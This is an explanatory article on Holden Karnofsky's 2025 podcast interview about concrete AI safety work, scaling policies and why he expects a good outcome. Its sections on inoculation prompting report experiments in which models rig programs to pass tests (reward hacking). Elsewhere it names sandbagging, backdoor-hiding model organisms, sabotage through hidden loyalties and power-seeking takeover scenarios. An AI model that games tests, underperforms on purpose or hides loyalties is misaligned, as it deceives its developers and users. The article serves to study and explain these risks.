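# Holden Karnofsky's 2025 80,000 Hours interview on concrete work to make AI safer

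## The interview, the speaker and the argument in outline

*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* is episode 226 of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want careers working on large global problems. The interview lasts about four and a half hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded it on 25 and 28 July 2025, and it came out on 30 October. Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had joined the AI company Anthropic that January, mostly gave career advice. He said that someone who wants to make AI less dangerous can now do it in a fairly normal job, with a boss, a defined task and a way to find out whether the work succeeded. He also made a wider argument about how dangerous the situation is, why it may turn out well anyway, and why he thinks it right to work for a company that is racing to build the technology.

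Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and Karnofsky prefers a narrower stand-in, AI that can do AI research and development by itself. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A system can be misaligned in undramatic ways. Karnofsky's example is an AI that cares more about fun and less about health than its developers wanted. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, compete to build the most capable general models.

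### Karnofsky's career and his job at Anthropic

In 2007 Karnofsky cofounded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply, as Wiblin and Harris recounted in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an earlier interview on the same podcast. He then cofounded Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $4 billion in grants to causes including pandemic control, farmed animal welfare and AI safety. He led it for seven years and sat on OpenAI's board for four of them. The foundation is 80,000 Hours' largest donor, which Wiblin disclosed at the start of the episode. Karnofsky was sceptical about AI risk at first, and took about 14 years to reach the point of working on little else.

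After leaving Open Philanthropy, he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he wrote about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Fortune (2025) reported in February that he had joined Anthropic in January. The company had not announced the hire. His wife is Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in the company.

Karnofsky's title is "member of technical staff", which nearly everyone at Anthropic holds. In the interview he described his job as advising the company on how to prepare for risks from advanced AI, and he reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Much of his work concerned what to revise in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and what its next generation might look like. He also led on threat modelling, which means deciding which dangers from future AI to plan for and what protection each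 one requires. He helped set priorities for security, where the main drawback is often lost productivity, so the company has to choose how secure to be, against what, and by when. He was also drafting ideas for dealing with "power grabs", in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control, and he hoped to persuade the company to adopt these ideas. Throughout the interview he said he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

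A responsible scaling policy is a company's published plan for the protections it intends to have in place when its AI reaches given capabilities. The idea dates from 2023, when Karnofsky was talking with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, about voluntary commitments that AI companies might actually adopt. Under the definition in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer specifies the level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or building bigger ones until those protections improve.

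Karnofsky explains the same thing as a set of if-then statements. If a model could help a random person make a biological weapon, the company tries to make that model hard to jailbreak, meaning hard to trick into ignoring its restrictions. If a model can do AI research by itself, the company must be able to argue convincingly in public that it has contained the risk of the model seeking power for its own purposes. He describes a company that cannot make that argument as "hoping to pause", which is much weaker than promising to pause.

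The weakness is deliberate. Many people read these policies as promises to stop regardless of what competitors did, but Karnofsky says neither he nor METR meant them that way. He says METR's original materials included an escape clause for a company whose competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, provided the company was open about what it was doing. He wanted the policies to push companies to prepare their protections and to give regulators a prototype. METR also presented them as a first step and did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough to contain the risk.

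His role does not appear to have changed much since the interview. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, and Karnofsky led its development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He published his own account of the changes the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, again noting that the views were his alone. *Holden Karnofsky*, an undated profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is an affiliate, lists the same post and focus.

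### From "call to vigilance" to job listings

For most of his time in the field, Karnofsky had little to offer anyone who asked how to help. His blog series "The most important century" argued that AI could make this the most consequential century in human history. The series ended with a post titled "Call to vigilance" rather than a call to action because, as he told Wiblin, he had no actions to suggest. Readers could follow the news and wait for something to do, which he calls the lamest part of the series.

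He remembers the field of about 2016 as offering two kinds of work. People could theorise about alignment, at a time when no AI system was capable enough to be interesting to experiment on, or they could raise awareness and recruit others. Both required a high tolerance for not knowing whether any of it was working. This also affected management at Open Philanthropy, which was funding the work, because with almost nothing to measure, telling a colleague that they had done well was only an opinion. Even when the community grew, nobody really knew who had joined, why, or whether their joining had done any good.

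By July 2023 he had something closer to a plan, which Wiblin and Harris presented as a four-part playbook. One part was alignment research, including an idea that Karnofsky said he in some ways hated, which was to wait until AI systems are roughly as capable as people, then set huge numbers of them to work on alignment and perhaps get the equivalent of thousands of years of human research in a few months. Another was standards and monitoring, so that developers measure how dangerous a system is before they deploy it and at least take any risk knowingly. A third was strong information security. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, has the model without paying to train it and can then retrain it.

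The remaining part was a successful and careful AI lab, and he hedged heavily about it. Such a company could spend its revenue on safety research, influence debates about regulation, and decide what the first very powerful systems are used for. It could also do great harm by shortening the time everyone else has to prepare. He called his view "not a ringing endorsement" and did not want listeners to conclude that they should start an AI lab.

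The playbook was a plan for humanity more than for a person looking for work, but two years later the emphasis had moved to what that person could do. Karnofsky says there is now "well-scoped object-level work", meaning safety projects with a clear goal, an employer and a way to tell whether they succeeded. 80,000 Hours counted 39 of them in the interview. Karnofsky says alignment research has changed the most. A researcher can take a model that cheats on programming tasks, try a remedy, and see whether it cheats less. This is possible because the models of mid-2025 were capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying but still unreliable enough that researchers could catch them.

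The other parts of the playbook had also changed. Almost all the leading AI companies had adopted some version of a responsible scaling policy, under various names. On security, Karnofsky had come to think that sabotage might matter more than theft, especially when someone trains a hidden loyalty into a model. He had also gone to work at a lab he considered both successful and careful, and said that a few years earlier he had not been sure a lab could be both. Wiblin announced the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in this field, and led with Karnofsky's claim that people no longer have to be self-starting theorists or policy specialists to contribute, since there is probably a use for whatever skills they have.

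### The argument in five premises

Karnofsky's case has five premises, scattered over several hours of conversation. He never set them out as a list.

1. Humanity is handling the arrival of AGI very badly. Asked how far the world was from a rational response, Karnofsky offered a scale of 0 to 10 and put humanity "pretty close to a 0". This does not come from a general suspicion of technology. With almost everything else he would go ahead and fix problems as they appear, and he thinks society over-regulates a lot of it. He makes an exception for AI because it would be the second species ever, after humans, that can invent its own technology and transform the world, and companies are building it as fast as they can for money. If everyone thought as he does, he says, the world would probably pause AI development, at least for a while, and then let developers proceed only with a very strong argument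 that the next system was safe.

2. A good outcome is still likely enough that modest reductions in risk count. Karnofsky's guess, which he calls subjective, is that "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job". The written summary from 80,000 Hours gives his odds as roughly 50/50, a little gloomier than what he said aloud. He did use the figure 50/50, but to say that the odds should be better than that if the companies taking precautions hold most of the resources. His opponents on this point think of safety as a threshold: effort achieves nothing until there is enough of it, and then it achieves nearly everything. On that picture a company that watches its models somewhat more closely has not made anyone safer. Karnofsky thinks it has, by some amount. He does not think such steps can bring the risk down to a low level, and he sees no way of getting there without government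 policy.

3. Many of these reductions are now ordinary jobs. This is the claim about well-scoped work, and it is what turns an opinion about odds into advice. It widens the range of people who might be useful, since the field now needs lawyers, security engineers and operations staff as well as machine learning researchers. When two options look about equally valuable, Karnofsky tells people to go where they will thrive, on the grounds that a close call usually means nobody knows which option does more good, while a person can often tell which job suits them.

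4. Some reductions are possible only from inside a frontier company. Karnofsky has three main routes in mind. A company can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough that competitors copy them. It can win recruits by being responsible, which pushes competitors to be more responsible too. And it can tell the world what the most powerful models do, both in tests and in real use, whether or not any competitor follows. He states this premise at two strengths. At first these are things that "you can only do" as a competitive frontier company; a few minutes later such a company is merely "in a much better position" to do them. The weaker version is easier to defend, and it leaves more room for outsiders.

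5. Joining the race is not defecting from a shared wish to slow down. Many people who fear AGI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, though all of them would be better off if all held back. Karnofsky accepts the ethics that go with this. With littering, say, people should do what they would want everyone who thinks like them to do. What he disputes is the description of the AI industry. Too many of the people in it, he says, do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Suppose everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies altogether. He would expect progress to slow slightly, and the world to be worse off on balance.

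The rest of the argument does not depend on the two claims about companies. Someone who thinks it is wrong to help build frontier models can still accept that the risk is high, that small reductions in it matter and that there are jobs in achieving them, and can then take such a job at a nonprofit or in government. Karnofsky would not object, since he does not think that everyone who wants to work on AI safety should do it at Anthropic. The argument depends much more on the claim that modest reductions matter. Without it, most of the projects would be pointless, and most of the reason for having a careful company at the frontier would be gone. The remaining reason would be the hope that evidence from inside such a company might one day alarm governments enough to regulate AI strictly.

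## The projects on the list and what makes them well scoped

Karnofsky had written a document titled "Examples of well-scoped object-level work for reducing AI risk" before the interview. He told 80,000 Hours that there is now far more of this work to do, though the concept is not new. A well-scoped project succeeds when a technical measure works, whereas an effort to raise awareness succeeds when other people agree with it.

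He thinks the older habit still distorts the field. When people in AI safety get excited that someone has loudly called AI scary, he wonders whether they are pleased that the risk went down or just that someone agrees with them. He would also like slightly fewer people to work in US federal policy. Many treat it as the default for anyone who does not do alignment research, and in mid-2025 he found the policy environment inhospitable.

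This kind of feedback only measures success at the task itself. It doesn't show whether that success makes a catastrophe less likely, and Karnofsky is much less sure about this than his enthusiasm for the list suggests.

### Twelve kinds of project

Karnofsky described most of the projects in about fifteen minutes. He warned that they were only the ones he knew about from working at an AI company, so the list is neither complete nor ranked. The projects fall into roughly twelve kinds.

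| Kind of work | One example |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Find changes to training that make a model cheat less on programming tasks |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a fault) | Train a model to hide backdoors in the code it writes, then work out how to catch it |
| Capability tests | Find out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is |
| Training AI for useful tasks | Make models better at forecasting |
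| Safeguards on deployed models | Detect and block requests for help with biological weapons |
| Model specifications (written accounts of how a model should behave) | Decide when a model should side with its user against the business that deployed it |
| Security against tampering | Let AI do most of a company's AI research without giving it the chance to sabotage that research |
| Public information | Measure what AI can do and where it is heading |
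| Incident records | Gather evidence of serious incidents while respecting customers' privacy |
| Model welfare | Give a model the option to end a conversation |
| Human-AI relationships | Track how many people say they are in love with an AI |
| Biosecurity | Develop and stockpile very effective masks |

Security work is well scoped because a team can build a system, see which parts are practical, and then ask colleagues to attack it. Capability tests are also well scoped. Karnofsky singles out a model's ability to underperform on purpose because it makes every other test harder to trust. He also values incident records because he thinks AI could have its equivalent of Chernobyl without anyone noticing.

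Other projects on the list are less clearly well scoped. For example, no experiment can determine how far a model should protect a user's long-term interests against the user's own wishes. Wiblin objected most to model welfare, because no one knows whether AI systems have experiences. Karnofsky replied that people may never know more about that than they do now, but he expects society to decide eventually that some AI systems deserve consideration. Developers will then be glad to have worked out ways for a model to leave a conversation, report its preferences or spend some computing power as it chooses. A developer can test whether the option to leave a conversation works, but still won't know whether using it benefits the model.

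He also described work on how people should deal with AI systems as counterparties, which he thought almost nobody was doing. Researchers routinely deceive models in experiments, and future models will read the papers. If a developer later offers a misaligned model a reward for admitting its misalignment, the model will need some reason to believe the offer.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

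Karnofsky's longest example is about reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by taking a shortcut that does not do what was wanted. A model asked for a working app might write the expected answers into the code so that the app looks right when someone tests it. His odd remedy is to tell the model during training that this is fine and that all that matters is technically completing the task, then tell it the opposite when it goes into real use. He said in July 2025 that this "apparently somewhat works".

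The reasoning is that training strengthens a tendency to cheat if the model earns its reward with a fake program when the instructions ask for a proper one. If the instructions ask for a fake, the model is following them by writing one, so training is less likely to change how it behaves when nobody asks for a fake.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, October 2025) tested the idea in four settings. The researchers took prompts paired with answers that showed some bad behaviour, added a request for that behaviour to each prompt, trained a model on the result, and then tested it without the request. In the coding setting, every training answer was a program rigged to pass the one test shown in the prompt. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. They tried four versions of the request, and all four worked better than the simpler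 approach of training as usual and adding an instruction to behave well afterwards. With two of them, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, presumably because it had learned to write tidy Python and follow instructions without picking up the habit of cheating.

Wichers and colleagues tested whether any mismatch between the training prompt and the later prompt would have the same effect by adding irrelevant instructions, such as not to use the language C#. These worked much worse. Requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, the untrained model ignored the requests, so they could not measure a correlation.

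The method is also fragile. In a setting about flattery, the model learned to tell users that their arithmetic was right. Telling it to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this far more than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Developers also have to know what fault they are guarding against before they can write the request. Early experiments in two settings suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

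Africa and Holmes (2026) measured that last weakness in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, training a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on similar rigged programs. Without inoculation, the model rigged 96.3% of its answers to new problems. With a version of inoculation that mixes in some honest examples, the rate fell to 4.9% under prompts that did not ask for rigging. But when the prompt repeated the training request, or something close to it, the rate rose to 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model when asked to rig its answers. So inoculation kept the behaviour largely out of ordinary use but left the model much more likely to rig answers on request than it was before training.

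Giving a rigged program to a user who asked for one does little harm. The larger worry is that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas too, which Africa and Holmes take as well established. They trained the same model on reckless advice about extreme sports, again with inoculation, and then asked it general questions unrelated to sport. When they included the training request, 32% of its answers were misaligned. They also cite work showing that a sentence structured like the training request can trigger the behaviour even when it means the opposite.

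Their fix replaces the English request with an invented word that exists only during training and no user can type. This cut the 32% to 0.1%. It did not work for flattery or harassment, and they say it hides the behaviour where users cannot reach it, without deleting it.

Karnofsky himself had raised a related doubt, that a remedy that seems to reduce reward hacking might only teach the model to hide it better. He was relying on current models being too unreliable to hide it well. Even so, a fall from 96% to 5% in ordinary use is a large gain from one added sentence and some clean examples. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. About a year after Karnofsky mentioned the example offhand in a podcast, there was a published test, a known failure and a partial fix, which is further than the older,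 more theoretical alignment research usually got.

### Cheapness and the cage-free campaigns

Inoculation prompting costs almost nothing, and Karnofsky considers low cost a large part of what makes a project worth doing. He wants measures that companies can adopt without losing the AI race, because companies will adopt them, and governments that later decide to regulate will then start from a higher baseline. But he thinks someone could also usefully develop a protection that no company would pay for today, in the hope that a law will require it later.

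Karnofsky got this view from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare. When the foundation became interested in the issue, many activists were staging protests with fake blood, handing out leaflets about veganism and hoping eventually to ban factory farming. The foundation hired Lewis Bollard, who favoured going to companies directly. Campaigners asked grocers and fast food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and once a few had agreed, the rest followed quickly. A law would have achieved more, but people fight over every line of a law, whereas ten protesters could be enough to persuade a company. Karnofsky says this was probably the foundation's most successful programme, and that it worked only because companies could do something cheap that helped the animals by more than a trivial amount.

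He estimated that companies keep "like 50%, maybe more" of their cage-free pledges, which was too low for those already due. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that tracks the pledges, found in August 2025 that companies had fulfilled 92% of those with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. That figure gives every pledge equal weight, however many hens it covers. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* puts the share of American laying hens in cage-free housing at 45.7%. The pledges cannot account for all of that, since several states, including California and Massachusetts, have cage-free laws.

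The 92% also leaves out every pledge due in 2025, and the results for those are worse. The Humane League (2026) found that most food manufacturers in the United States followed through, though some removed their policies or stopped reporting. The grocery chain Kroger missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Mukha's *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (2026) reports that in China most of the businesses that promised to switch to cage-free eggs by 2025 have not. A campaigners' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), names ten international companies that had promised cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed reaching that goal in Asia. One of them, the hotel group IHG, reported that 99.2% of its US hotels met its commitment, but none of its hotels in Greater China did.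 Unilever, which the Open Wing Alliance had praised in 2025, has said it will drop its goal of 100% cage-free eggs worldwide.

Several of these companies blame the supply or price of cage-free eggs outside their main markets, which fits Karnofsky's explanation. Companies kept the promises that were fairly cheap to keep and began rewriting the others. A similar campaign in AI could probably secure cheap protections and hold companies to them, but it would be a poor way to get expensive ones.

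Karnofsky says the comparison with animal advocacy is loose, since AI companies are bigger than most food companies and readier to ignore a protest. He also thinks more of the work in AI safety lies in figuring out what to ask for, because animal advocates had a fairly clear demand and people in AI safety mostly do not. Someone has to take a half-formed idea, find the many ways it fails inside a real company, and fix them. After that, persuading companies may be easy, since they already compete for staff by claiming to care about safety, and press coverage can make employees uncomfortable if their own company lags behind. Wiblin is not convinced, pointing out that xAI was still hiring after the press reported that its model, Grok, had recently started identifying itself as Hitler. Karnofsky accepts that some companies will always be worse than others, but says that even xAI has a safety policy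 and takes some precautions.

Projects also differ in whether they help when only some companies adopt them, a point Karnofsky touches on later in the interview while discussing security. A grocer that goes cage-free helps its own hens whatever other grocers do, but the value of some AI protections depends on what other companies do. Suppose ten companies have similar models and three of them make theirs impossible to steal. A government that wants a model will steal from one of the other seven, so the three have added very little safety. Protection against tampering helps even if only some companies adopt it. If attackers have planted hidden loyalties in seven of the ten models, the world is much better off having three it can rely on, and customers have a reason to switch to them. For someone choosing a project, this difference seems as important as low cost, and it is the main reason Karnofsky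 would shift effort from preventing theft to preventing sabotage.

### Hacking and mass persuasion

Karnofsky thinks people overrate two of the dangers that AI companies and legislators commonly plan for, one of which is cyberattacks. He judges a predicted threat by asking whether it extends something that has already done serious harm, a method he developed with analysts working with GovAI.

Karnofsky finds few precedents for catastrophe in hacking. Ordinary cybercrime does real damage, for example when a company pays a fake invoice, but he expects AI to increase it gradually. He finds espionage hard to judge and would like governments to explain what they fear. Attacks on power or water systems get the most attention but have done surprisingly little harm, because operators can usually restart the system by hand within hours. He finds even Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine underwhelming.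 A catastrophic attack would need an AI that could do the work of a whole skilled team, and he suspects there will be "bigger fish to fry" by then. He takes worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, more seriously. Two very damaging worms spread in the year that someone leaked secret hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and AI might find flaws as serious as the ones those tools exploited. But defenders could use the same AI to find and patch those flaws first, and AI companies could help by giving them early access.

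AI models have become much better at hacking since he said this, which weakens some of his reasons more than others. The need for a whole skilled team is less of a safeguard when a single model can do more of the team's work. His points about harm are less affected, because operators can still restart a plant by hand and societies can still go back to the more cumbersome security of 1990 if they have to. A model's break-in to a test network doesn't disprove either point, though damage that outlasted the repairs would.

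Karnofsky's case for making hacking a low priority is weakest in assuming that defenders will be quick. He judges persuasion by asking what a million more experts would achieve, and says very little. A million more security experts, though, would surely find a great many software flaws. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether defenders or attackers act on the flaws first, and Wiblin worried that operators of critical infrastructure would be slow to use the new tools. Karnofsky is probably right to rank hacking below biological weapons, where defences are much weaker, but "low priority" looks harder to defend than it did in July 2025.

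Karnofsky is skeptical of one specific claim about persuasion, that AI could talk strangers into almost anything. Political campaigns have spent heavily on trying to change votes, and the research finds tiny effects. He knows of studies in which AI greatly shifted people's stated opinions, but he thinks they mostly ask about subjects people have barely considered and will never act on. Changing what someone does is much harder. He accepts that this could change, and expects experiments on political persuasion to give some warning if it does.

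Karnofsky does worry about AI companions. He imagines 1% or 10% of the population becoming so loyal to an AI that they will believe its claims or follow its instructions. Many people would call that persuasion too, so his ranking depends partly on what he counts as persuasion. We can't infer much about what a trusted companion could do over several years from evidence that one advertisement or one conversation rarely changes a vote.

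### Work that backfires

Near the end of the interview, Wiblin asked whether someone doing this well-scoped work could be 60% confident of helping. Karnofsky did not think so, at least for people who hope to improve the very long-run future. He suspected the figure was even closer to 50% than the 51% that people in the field used to quote.

Alignment research can do harm in several ways. A promising technique might draw people away from one that would have worked, or make a company feel safe enough to go faster. A method for controlling AI might help the wrong people take power. Someone who does excellent research might annoy the one person whose cooperation mattered. Karnofsky also allows that AI systems might have run things better than people, in which case keeping them under control would be a mistake. He says anyone who wants a smaller but more dependable benefit should perhaps work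 on global poverty or farm animal welfare.

Wiblin pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the hope of doubling the whole field. Karnofsky replied that, statistically, individual errors partly cancel out. If each person's work has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, independently of everyone else's, then with a hundred people there is about a 54% chance that more will help than do harm, and an 8% chance of a tie. With ten thousand people, the chance that more will help than do harm is about 98%.

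The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is its assumption about luck. He says only that people's errors are partly independent. If the main danger is that visible progress on safety makes everyone overconfident, everyone's work fails together and adding people does not help. His advice to individuals still holds, since a slightly favourable bet on something enormous can be worth making, but having a high-feedback job does not prove that someone is doing good.

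### Getting one of the jobs

That uncertainty is also why he puts so much weight on personal fit once several options look competitive. He does not want anyone to force themselves into a job they hate because it is supposed to be important. To find options, he suggests making a list of organisations, perhaps sorted by number of openings, and leaning a little towards nonprofits because companies will otherwise dominate it. He also suggests reading job boards and talking to people. Five years earlier, funders most wanted people who could start organisations, but he says there are now plenty of good ones to join.

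Karnofsky used the word "insane" about people who are worried about AI and have never looked for a job in the field, then advised them more mildly to "at least take a look". He did not promise that they would find anything. He claimed that almost any skill has a use in AI safety, but employers may still have vacancies for only a small fraction of the people who want to do the work. Neither he nor Wiblin said how many people apply for each post, which a reader deciding whether to retrain would most want to know.

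Wiblin and Karnofsky discussed earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Wiblin thought that a job in the field would usually do more good, but that many people could not get one and should seriously consider donating. Karnofsky agreed that the case for donations was getting stronger. There is more to fund, and it is awkward for one or two large foundations to pay for everything, especially when the largest has ties to him and through him to Anthropic. But he thought Wiblin was defining the field too narrowly, since AI companies also need lawyers and business staff. Wiblin answered that most people in the world could not get a job at Anthropic or anywhere like it, if only because of where they live, and Karnofsky agreed.

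## The "success without dignity" argument

Karnofsky's career advice assumes that ordinary, imperfect work can change the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, wrote in a 2022 post about "death with dignity" that it almost certainly could not. He said that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, but that people should keep working on it, without deluding themselves about the likely result, because slightly improving terrible odds is more dignified than not trying.

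Karnofsky replied in 2023 with a post called "Success without dignity". He told 80,000 Hours he thinks people conflate how well humanity acts with how well things turn out. Humanity might handle AI responsibly and die anyway, or handle it terribly and be fine. He thinks governments did a lot wrong during COVID, some of it actively harmful, but scientists quickly produced a vaccine that greatly reduced the danger. He also thinks the world is dealing with climate change very badly, but solar power may become cheap enough to bring emissions well below what anyone expected.

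These examples show that a bad response can be survivable, but they are poor evidence that good outcomes come from luck. Karnofsky himself has guessed that much of the recent progress in solar power came from subsidies, which were a good policy choice. Both problems also left people time to react after the harm had started. Incompetence can also create its own dangers. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov argues that people in the field spend too little time on scenarios where humanity responds to superintelligence with extreme incompetence.

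Karnofsky has strengthened his claim since 2023. That year he gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field barely grew. By July 2025 he was calling a happy ending probable, a change he had explained in a private document, "Less Dignity, More Hope". The "less dignity" in the title refers mostly to politics. In 2023 prominent scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and Britain held an international summit. After that, even moderate attempts at regulation met great hostility and failed.

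The hope came mainly from the pace of the technology. Older writing about AI often included a chart that placed a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, so a machine that matched the first would soon surpass the second. Karnofsky thinks events have proved that chart wrong. He estimates that AI passed the village idiot with GPT-4 in 2023 and that researchers had since had more than two years with models worth studying.

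### Human-level AI first, superintelligence second

Karnofsky's scenario begins with AI roughly as capable as people, with its own strengths and weaknesses. These systems might be only partly aligned. He compares them to the many humans who would like to rule the world, know they can't, and settle for following the rules and enjoying life. People with bad values do a lot of useful work, and he thinks fairly simple precautions could get useful work out of these systems too.

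By the time superintelligence arrives, humanity has whatever the human-level systems produced. That might be better alignment methods, evidence of danger convincing enough to make governments act, a way for rivals to verify that each is keeping an agreement, or software that detects and stops dangerous AI much as antivirus programs stop viruses. Karnofsky doesn't predict which of these would matter.

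Karnofsky thinks a few months could be enough because there could be so many AI workers. A million of them, each as productive as a person, would do 250,000 person-years of work in three months, or 2.5 million at ten times human speed. Even if developers assigned only one worker in twenty to safety, those workers would do 12,500 person-years of work at human speed.

Person-years overstate how much safety research AI labour could do, though, because some research has to happen in sequence and many alignment experiments need computing power that companies will also want for building the next model. The workers not assigned to safety will be making AI more capable, which brings the superintelligent phase closer. The scenario therefore depends on AI labour being able to transform safety research without first transforming everything else.

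Wiblin objected that there are many ways to fail. Even if misalignment is solved, for example, a person could use AI to seize power, or people could mistreat AI systems on a vast scale. Karnofsky answered that he did not see any one of these as a 50% risk. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because smaller risks add up. With four hypothetical independent risks of 15% each, the chance of escaping all of them is only 52%. His better answer is that the risks are not independent, because cooperative human-level AI would help with all of them.

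### Why AI research is the threshold

Karnofsky calls research and development the human superpower. People run the planet because they invent things, not because they are the strongest or fastest animals. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with nearly all the resources and the advantage of defending. Better technology is the main thing he can think of that has historically overcome both advantages. A large number of new minds also reliably improves technology, even if none of them is a genius.

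Karnofsky watches AI's ability to do AI research in particular, partly because it would be an early sign that AI can do research in general, and partly because AI could then speed up its own improvement. This ability is also unusually easy to measure. To find out whether AI can do robotics research, somebody would have to assemble teams of AI systems, give them as much help as possible, and keep testing them. He knew of nobody doing that for robotics, but AI companies do it for AI research every day because they want to automate their own work.

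If AI matches human researchers mind for mind, Karnofsky puts the chance of a capabilities explosion at 50/50, but he gave that figure for two different events. He first applied it to several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months. A few minutes later, he applied it to "godlike" intelligence within a year, a much more extreme outcome.

The main argument against an explosion is that AI progress depends on computer chips, and a million new researchers would not increase the supply of chips. Karnofsky replies that companies already pay enormous sums for a few excellent researchers, so they evidently think talent speeds them up. He adds that a company with unlimited talent and scarce chips would reorganise itself around methods that use less computing. Wiblin also raises the objection that the number of human researchers has grown hugely over the past 50 years without speeding up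 discovery. Karnofsky accepts that discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, and doubts that Galileo would find anything as important if he were alive now. But he expects the increase from AI to be large enough to outweigh this.

### How long the window has lasted

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by December 2026 the period Karnofsky found encouraging had lasted three years and nine months. That is longer than the old chart implied, and researchers have used the time, but mostly to study models that were worse than people at research. In July 2025 Karnofsky still described AI as below human level at R&D, so the phase in which AI does the safety work had not yet started.

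In some fields AI may go through that phase very quickly. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Progress is slower elsewhere. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models still lack basic learning abilities and that it is naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. "Roughly human-level" is therefore a loose description, because these systems are far ahead of people at some things and behind at others.

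Forecasts have shortened. Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Later that November he hosted a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. These figures allow for the possibility that AI won't be able to automate research in time. Karnofsky's 50/50 leaves that out, so Erdil could agree with him and still say 20%. Erdil had argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that AGI was three decades away, but his median for full automation is now 2040.

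Paul Christiano, who helped Karnofsky develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, is more worried. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of controlling such a system, and he hoped that AI systems would find a solution during the explosion. This is very close to Karnofsky's scenario, but Christiano finds it frightening to rely on. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and he wants them to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

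### Misaligned without seeking power

The human-level phase only works if imperfect AI systems mostly do what people ask. Karnofsky therefore relies on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between AI that is merely misaligned and AI that is also power-seeking. He thinks today's models are plainly misaligned. For example, they cheat on programming tasks, and developers can't reliably stop users from tricking them. But in mid-2025 he saw only small, disputed signs of models seeking to take over the world.

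His main reason is how companies train AI. The argument for power-seeking that he finds most convincing is that companies will eventually want AI to be good at open-ended goals. If a developer tells a model to make money by any means, gives it a long time and rewards it for the result, the model may well learn that deceiving people and hoarding resources help it succeed. He used to think this kind of training was obviously coming. But companies have got further than he expected by training on short tasks that are easy to check, such as fixing a program, and these do much less to reward acquiring power. Companies might automate AI research this way, and then have many automated researchers to help make open-ended training safe.

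Nate Soares, MIRI's president, does not think the type of task offers much protection. Karnofsky wrote up a long exchange between them in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that really matters, including alignment research, is dangerous by default. As Karnofsky understood him, an AI trained only to predict text would either never reach human-level intelligence or have to become power-seeking to get there. One reader who responded to Karnofsky attributed part of the disagreement to different views of how research works. The reader thought Soares sees progress as limited mainly by people's ability to notice and drop wrong ideas, while the reader believed that finding useful partial ideas was the slower step. If Soares is right about what limits research, doing it well requires a mind that keeps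 questioning its own approach, and it is harder to be sure that such a mind will leave its developers' restrictions alone.

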